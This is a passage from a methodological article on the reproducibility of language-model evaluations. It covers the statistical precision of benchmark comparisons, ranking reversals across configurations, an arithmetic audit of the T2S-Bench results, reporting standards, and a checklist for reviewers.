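Four runs with different prompts therefore give a more precise estimate than ten with the same prompt. This holds only if the prompts are a fair sample of those a careful evaluator might use. In a comparison of two models, any effect the setup has equally on both cancels out, so *S* should measure only how much the gap between their scores changes with the setup.

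Repeats are still useful when answers vary a lot. In another of Miller's examples, a comparison on 198 questions (the size of GPQA-Diamond) can reliably detect a difference of about 13 points with one run per model and about 7.5 points with ten. The evaluator should average the runs for each question before computing the standard error. Treating 500 questions with ten runs each as 5,000 independent questions would greatly understate the error. Anthropic notes that Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, handles this correctly through its `epochs` setting.

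Temperature zero removes most of the variation between runs, but it doesn't necessarily make a score more precise. If a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the total variance per question is ¼ both for one sampled answer and at temperature zero, where the model always picks its likelier answer. At temperature zero, all of that variance comes from differences between questions, so averaging more runs no longer reduces it.

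### How often the setup reverses a ranking

*SafetyRepro* mainly studies how the setup affects rankings. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five safety and bias benchmarks, all with 4-bit weights. They varied the prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of solved examples and the scoring method. Four benchmarks had 48 valid configurations each and the fifth had 12, which gives 612 scores for the three models.

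For each pair of models, they calculated the percentage of configurations that put the pair in the less common order. The table shows the least stable pair on each benchmark. At 50%, each model would lead in half the configurations.

| Benchmark | All configurations (%) | Generated answers only (%) | Rankings that occurred, out of six possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 | 36.1 | 5 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 43.8 | 25.0 | 4 |
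| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 35.4 | 36.1 | 5 |
| XSTest (refusal of harmless requests) | 29.2 | 36.1 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias) | 25.0 | Not tested | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could have produced any ranking of the three models by choosing the configuration. Mixing generated answers with log-likelihood scoring explains part of the instability on TruthfulQA and BBQ, but rankings also reversed when the researchers looked only at generated answers. Removing configurations in which any model had more than 5% unreadable answers barely changed the results, so parse failures don't explain the instability.

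These percentages are easy to misread because they come from the least stable pair, and any difference in score, even a single question, counts as a lead. Nearly equal models will often swap places for trivial reasons. Leaving out the step-by-step prompt and the highest temperature, which are less standard for these benchmarks, reduced the TruthfulQA figure from 47.9% to 40.7%.

The models are also small and old. In a narrower test with four configurations, the gap between the highest and lowest XSTest scores shrank from 34.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 6.8 for the 32-billion-parameter version. On TruthfulQA it grew from 49.4 to 63.1 points, so larger models aren't always less sensitive to configuration. The study is strong evidence that one configuration isn't enough to rank models with close scores, but it doesn't show how often current models with very different scores would change order.

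### When to claim that one model is better

A reasonable rule is to claim that A is better than B on a benchmark only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The harness has passed its tests, and the lead is clearly larger than any gap the same-model checks have left unexplained or could have missed.
2. The 95% interval for the paired difference excludes zero, after averaging repeated runs and allowing for related questions and the number of comparisons.
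3. A leads with every reasonable prompt and scorer that the evaluator chose before seeing the test scores.

The third condition is strict, and a small reversal with one of many prompts may not matter much. In that case, the evaluator can report the average lead and its range across the prompts, and claim only an average lead.

In the 500-question example, A's lead fails the second condition. The evaluator should report that A scored 3.0 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 6.1, and that the test doesn't establish which model is better. The evaluator also shouldn't call the models equal, since the data are compatible with a six-point advantage for A. Running both models on another 600 or so questions would be a better use of money than repeating the same 500 at temperature zero.

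## Judging a published comparison, and what to record

Readers of a published comparison usually see only the final scores, but these can be enough to reveal a fault. In March 2026, for example, Wang and colleagues used T2S-Bench, the source of the MemGPT question, to compare 45 models through hosted APIs and local runs. They argued that score differences mainly reflect capability because every model had the same input text, answer schema and scoring. Their results table gives reason to doubt this for seven of the models.

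### How T2S-Bench tested the models

The main test has 500 multiple-choice questions about systems described in scientific papers. The percentages in the results table imply the following mix:

- 204 questions on fault localization, such as which component could have caused a failure
- 120 on boundary testing, such as whether a backup route exists when a connection fails
- 107 on counterfactual reasoning, such as what would change without a certain connection
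- 69 on functional mapping, such as which component acts as a buffer

Fifteen PhD-level experts checked the questions and answers. In a smaller test of 87 passages, models extract a system's structure as a graph, labelling the nodes in one part and supplying the links in the other. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped decide which passages to keep and were later tested on them, which may have favored these two models.

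Some models ran behind commercial APIs, some ran locally with Hugging Face's library, and some open-weight models ran on other services that accept OpenAI-style requests. All ran at temperature zero. The multiple-choice test used an answer-only instruction and a shorter output limit than the structure test.

The harness also moved instructions to the user message for APIs that didn't handle system messages reliably. In the structure test, if an API returned an empty answer field, the harness looked for the answer in the reasoning text. The paper describes no such fallback for multiple choice. Its evaluation appendix also doesn't give the output limits in tokens, each model's route or the number of replies that the extractor couldn't read.

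### What partial credit reveals

Because only F1 gives partial credit, the gap between a model's average F1 and exact match (EM) is the credit it earned on questions it did not match exactly. Dividing the gap by the share of those questions gives

average partial credit = (F1 − EM) / (100 − EM).

For GPT-4o, this is (79.24 − 61.80) / (100 − 61.80) = 0.46. A model that gives readable answers will usually get a fair amount of partial credit, because many of its wrong selections include at least one correct option, while a missing or unreadable answer gets none.

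| Model | EM (%) | F1 (%) | Average partial credit | Estimated unreadable replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.80 | 79.24 | 0.46 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.40 | 54.19 | 0.42 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 50.40 | 60.85 | 0.21 | 26 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 46.60 | 57.00 | 0.19 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 57.00 | 63.76 | 0.16 | 28 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 24.40 | 36.21 | 0.16 | 49 |
| GLM-4.5 | 37.00 | 43.92 | 0.11 | 48 |
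| GLM-4.6 | 28.80 | 33.36 | 0.06 | 61 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 4.20 | 4.83 | 0.01 | 94 |

Of the 45 models, 38 get partial credit between 0.31 and 0.55. The other seven, at the bottom of the table, get 0.21 or less. Low ability doesn't explain this gap well, because GPT-4o-mini has fewer exact matches than GLM-4.6 but more than six times as much partial credit.

To estimate the last column, let *u* be the percentage of unreadable replies and *p* the average credit for a wrong but readable answer. Only the wrong but readable answers earn partial credit, so

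F1 − EM = *p* × (100 − EM − *u*),

which gives

*u* = 100 − EM − (F1 − EM) / *p*.

The table uses *p* = 0.45, which is close to GPT-4o's value. For GLM-4.6, *u* is 71.20 − 4.56 / 0.45, or about 61%.

These percentages are inferred from published totals, not counted from replies. They assume that an unreadable answer scores zero on both metrics and that each model's readable mistakes would score about the same as GPT-4o's. Varying *p* from 0.31 to 0.55, the range among the 38 models, gives estimates of 56% to 63% for GLM-4.6 and 94% to 95% for MiniMax-M2. The estimate for Llama-3.1-405B is less certain, at 16% to 31%.

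For MiniMax-M2, we need only the weaker assumption that its readable answers were no worse than random guesses. Choosing one of four options at random earns an average F1 of at least 0.25, however many options are correct. MiniMax-M2 averaged 0.048, so under this assumption no more than 19% of its replies can have been readable (0.048 / 0.25).

### Testing the method where the failures are known

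Qian and colleagues' comparison of 15 models on financial reports can be used to check this method because it lists the share of invalid outputs next to every score. An output is invalid, and counts as wrong, if the request failed, the model refused, the token limit cut off the answer or the format was wrong.

One task asks models to select every figure that belongs to a given accounting concept, which resembles a question with several correct options. Six of the strongest models had no invalid outputs on it, to the nearest percent, and earned partial credit of 0.64 to 0.69. Setting *p* to their average of 0.66 gives these estimates for three models that did have invalid outputs:

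| Model | Exact selections (%) | F1 (%) | Estimated invalid (%) | Reported invalid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 67.4 | 73.7 | 23 | 23 |
| Plutus-8B | 0.2 | 10.7 | 84 | 71 |

The method is accurate to about a point for the two Qwen models, but its result for Plutus-8B is 13 points too high, probably because a weak model's readable mistakes score lower than a strong model's. It is therefore better for detecting a serious problem than for measuring its size.

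The reported rates also help readers interpret the ranking. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made the second-highest share of exact selections, although 23% of its outputs were invalid. Among its valid outputs, the share was about 88%, well above the leading model's 71.8%. The 88% may overstate the model's ability, because the outputs that ran out of tokens could have been for the hardest items. Readers can see this uncertainty in Qian and colleagues' own table but not in the one for T2S-Bench.

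### Other explanations for the low credit

A wrong letter gets no credit when only one option is correct, so a model could give readable answers and still have low partial credit if most of its errors were on single-answer questions. Fault localization is a good test of this because F1 is far above EM there for most models, so many of its questions must have several correct options. On these questions, GPT-4o gets partial credit of 0.51 and GPT-4o-mini 0.49, while GLM-4.6 gets about 0.1 and MiniMax-M2 0.01, so the type of question doesn't explain the gap.

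The scorer may have rejected answers that a person could read, such as "A, C" when the prompt asked for no spaces. The low scores would still be an evaluation artifact, but with a different cause.

Some models may also have ignored the required format, which says little about how well they understand scientific text.

Truncation during reasoning is a likely cause of some of the seven. SGLang's *Reasoning Parser* documentation describes a common arrangement in which the server returns reasoning and the final answer in separate fields. If the output is cut off during reasoning, a harness that reads only the answer field would find it empty. An EvalScope troubleshooting page attributes empty outputs to a limit that is too short, and one reasoning model's very low accuracy to reasoning text that the harness had not removed.

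The structure test helps separate these causes because it allows longer output. Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking scored 42.6% on nodes and 77.6% on links, similar to other Qwen models, so it could produce readable output under the higher limit. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Llama-3.1-405B also had ordinary structure scores. GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 scored below 12% on both parts, which suggests a more general fault in how the harness called them or read their replies.

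Truncation can't be the whole explanation, however, because two other Qwen models with "Thinking" in their names earned normal partial credit on multiple choice, and Llama-3.1-405B has no reasoning mode. Differences between hosts may have contributed. In Epoch AI's tests, for instance, hosts handled GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than an established Qwen model.

Two rows of the table come close to a same-model check. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 57.0%, and "DeepSeek-reasoner (R1)" scored 76.6% with normal partial credit. If about 28% of the first model's replies were unreadable, its accuracy on the rest was 79%, close to the other entry's score. The two names may not refer to the same weights, but a 20-point gap between two entries labelled R1 should have prompted a check of the raw replies.

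### What would settle the question

Counting the unreadable replies in the original outputs would settle it. Without those outputs, an outsider can rerun the test, because Wang and colleagues announced the release of the data and evaluation code. Even 20 questions would be informative, since about 12 of the replies should be unreadable if the rate for GLM-4.6 is 61%.

Finding no fault in a rerun would be weaker evidence, because the host may have updated its software since the original test. The safest design is to run GLM-4.6 twice on the same questions, once with the original settings and once with a high output limit and an extractor that accepts more answer formats. If the score rises from about 29% to about 70%, the original settings probably caused the low score.

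### Which conclusions depend on the suspect scores

The paper describes GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 as older or smaller architectures and attributes their low scores to limited capacity and weaker instruction training. This explanation is the paper's most doubtful conclusion. If the estimates are right, GLM-4.6 answered about 74% of its readable questions correctly, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score of 76.8%. The readable questions may have been easier than average, so this doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

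Another of the paper's conclusions is that size alone doesn't produce better reasoning, partly because Llama-3.1-70B beat the 405B version on exact match, 56.6% to 50.4%. But only the 70B version received normal partial credit. If 26% of the 405B version's replies were unreadable, it got about 68% of the others right, which would reverse the order. The paper's other example is safer, since Qwen3-32B beat the 235B Thinking model 69.4% to 60.8% and both received normal partial credit.

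The paper also reports that models that extract structure well also answer questions well. It cites GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 as examples of models that do poorly at both, but a fault that made their replies unreadable in both tests would produce the same pattern. The correlation may still hold among the other models, but these two shouldn't count as evidence for it.

Evaluation artifacts are less likely to have changed the top of the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest exact match, at 81.4%, and earns normal partial credit. None of the seven suspect models has an estimated accuracy above 80% on its readable answers. Gemini's 4.6-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still uncertain, because without item scores a reader can calculate only an unpaired 95% interval, which runs from about −0.4 to 9.6 points.

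The average exact match over all 45 models is 52.1%, which the T2S-Bench project page also highlights. Leaving out the seven suspect models raises it only to 55.2%, so the conclusion that current models have much room to improve on this test doesn't depend on those seven.

The partial credit scores support the paper's training result. Qwen2.5-7B's exact match rose from 28.8% to 46.1% after training on similar questions, and its average partial credit was normal before (0.43) and after (0.51). Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern. So the models probably learned more than how to write readable answers, although they may have become better at judging how many options to select.

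The paper's conclusion that fault localization is the hardest category also deserves caution because of the metric. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact match is 16 points lower there than on counterfactual questions, but the difference in F1 is only three points. Much of the apparent difficulty may come from having to select several options exactly.

### Checks that need only arithmetic

There are 204 fault localization questions, so every exact match score in that category must be a whole number divided by 204. GLM-4.6's reported 26.43% doesn't match any such fraction. Its other scores imply 55 correct answers, or 26.96%, so the reported figure is probably a typing error.

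Comparing tables can reveal larger mistakes. The main table lists DeepSeek-chat with an exact match of 60.20% and a node score of 47.58%. The breakdown by scientific field lists its overall exact match as 47.58%, so at least part of its row in the breakdown seems to contain scores from the wrong test. Comparing the text with the tables can also reveal mistakes. The text puts GPT-5.2 among the top three models on multiple choice, but the two leaders and three other models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-reasoner) all scored higher than its 71.8%.

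Errors like these show that someone transferred numbers by hand, which is a good reason to generate published tables directly from the saved results. The main results may still be correct.

### What published comparisons leave out

Papers often omit details. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers published from 2023 to 2025 at five leading machine learning and language conferences. They used a language model to identify 9,018 in which researchers ran open-weight models locally, and checked samples of its decisions by hand.

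Of these 9,018 papers, 6,761 (75%) linked to code or a project page. Most of the links led to GitHub repositories, where the results were:

| What the repository contained | Number |
|---|---|
| Code and a list of required software | 3,860 |
| Code without such a list | 1,778 |
| No code (deleted, empty or only documentation) | 460 |

Only 820 of the 2,257 papers without a link named the inference engine, as did 180 of the 460 whose repositories had no code. That leaves 1,717 papers, or 19% of the total, with neither usable code nor the name of an engine. The share that can't be reproduced exactly is probably much larger, because a list of required software may not specify versions, and naming an engine doesn't reveal its settings.

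Reporting is also poor outside academic papers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that, in a large collection of benchmark results, model providers named the platform serving their model only 2% of the time and gave generation settings such as temperature less than a quarter of the time.

### What to report for each route

Pape and colleagues base their reporting advice on how much the evaluator controls:

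| Route | What to report |
|---|---|
| Local run | Engine and version, exact model files and precision, hardware, decoding settings, chat template handling, and optimizations such as prefix caching; if possible, a container or a list of exact software versions |
| Hosted API | Provider, exact model name, date, every request parameter, and any revision or fingerprint that the API returns |
| Router | Router and its version, routing policy, the host and model behind each request where available, and whether retries or fallbacks were on |

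They recommend repeating important evaluations on hosted APIs and treating the results as specific to the date they were run. They also ask researchers to publish the score for each item. If an earlier study doesn't name its engine, researchers should rerun its model in their own engine before claiming a better score.

This advice would not have been enough to expose the problem in T2S-Bench, because it focuses on how the models run. Verma adds the missing items: the output limit, with figures for output length and truncation; the versions of the extractor and scorer; and each raw reply, extracted answer and reason for failure.

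Verma recommends creating the record before the run starts, since one reconstructed later may omit the setting that mattered. An automatic check can reject a run if required fields are missing or if the model revision is a label such as "main" that may point to different files next month. A complete record lets others audit and repeat a test, but reproducing the exact output may also require the same request order, batches and cache state.

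### A shared format for results

Every Eval Ever, a project led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, provides a common JSON format for evaluation results. It has four blocks:

- **Source:** who produced the result and how
- **Model:** which model the evaluator tested, and whether through a hosted API or a local engine
- **Configuration:** the generation settings
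- **Results:** the scores and how to interpret them

Contributors can add the prompt and output for each item. The project provides tools that convert results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, but the converted file can include outputs only if the harness saved them. All three harnesses can save individual prompts and outputs, though lm-evaluation-harness does so only if the evaluator sets the `--log_samples` option.

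The format allows blank fields. IBM Research explains that this keeps valuable results in the collection even when their documentation is incomplete, and it makes the gaps visible. An entry for T2S-Bench, for example, could give a temperature of zero but would have to leave the output limit blank. However, contributors may leave out awkward details, so a valid file may not be an adequate record.

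The collection had about 230,000 results when IBM Research described it. It keeps conflicting results for the same model side by side, and nobody can silently overwrite an entry. The team reran models on tasks from the HELM leaderboard and converted both sets of scores to the format. Most of the scores agreed closely, and the team traced the discrepancies to faults in procedure.

### An example run record

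The record below describes an invented comparison between a hosted model and a local one, with the same score difference as the 500-question example in the section on uncertainty. A real record would contain full hashes and links to the saved files.

| Field | Hosted model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 November 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
| Model | example-pro-2026-10-01 | example-32b, revision a1b2c3d, 16-bit weights |
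| Service or engine | Developer's API; engine and hardware unknown | vLLM 0.23, one H100 GPU |
| Questions | 500, dataset revision d4e5f6a | Same 500 |
| Saved messages | Hash 7d86… | Hash 7d86… |
| Chat template | Hidden | Hash e3b0…; start tokens checked |
| Temperature and top-p | Not adjustable | 0.6 and 0.95, as the developer recommends |
| Repetition penalty | Not adjustable | 1.0 (off) |
| Reasoning | High effort | On |
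| Output limit | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Median and 95th percentile output | 2,100 and 9,500 tokens | 2,900 and 14,000 tokens |
| Answer format | Marked final line | Marked final line |
| Extractor and scorer | Version 1.3 | Version 1.3 |
| Retries after network errors | 4 | 0 |
| Valid answers | 494 | 488 |
| Parse failures | 1 | 5 |
| Truncated replies | 2 | 7 |
| Refusals | 3 | 0 |
| Unresolved errors | 0 | 0 |
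| Exact match | 355 of 500 (71.0%) | 340 of 500 (68.0%) |
| Raw replies and item scores | Published, hash 2c26… | Published, hash fcde… |

The comparison needs three more entries:

- **Paired result:** Only the hosted model was right on 40 questions and only the local model on 25. The hosted model led by 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 6.1.
- **Same-model check:** A second open-weight model scored 0.6 points higher through a host than in the local setup, with an interval from −2.0 to 3.2.
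- **Exceptions:** None. Both models received the same system and user messages.

A reader can use the record to check whether lost answers explain the hosted model's lead. The local model had 12 truncated or unreadable replies, all scored as zero. Even if all 12 had been correct, it would have had 352 correct answers, fewer than the hosted model's 355. Lost answers therefore can't explain the whole lead, though chance still could.

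### A checklist for reviewers

1. Find the route, exact version, output limit and reasoning setting for every model. Ask for any that are missing.
2. Look for the number of parse failures, truncated replies, refusals and errors for each model, and how the harness scored them.
3. Compare each score with guessing. If the paper reports both EM and F1, calculate the average partial credit and look for models far below the rest.
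4. Look for sudden drops that ability doesn't easily explain, such as a model that does well on one task and collapses on a similar one with a shorter limit.
5. Check that the percentages match whole numbers of questions and that the text and tables agree.
6. List every exception to the shared protocol and the models it affected.
7. Ask whether the researchers ran at least one open-weight checkpoint through both the hosted and the local route.
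8. Ask for item scores and raw replies, then read about ten replies from the model with the most surprising result.
9. Remove the suspect models and see which conclusions remain.
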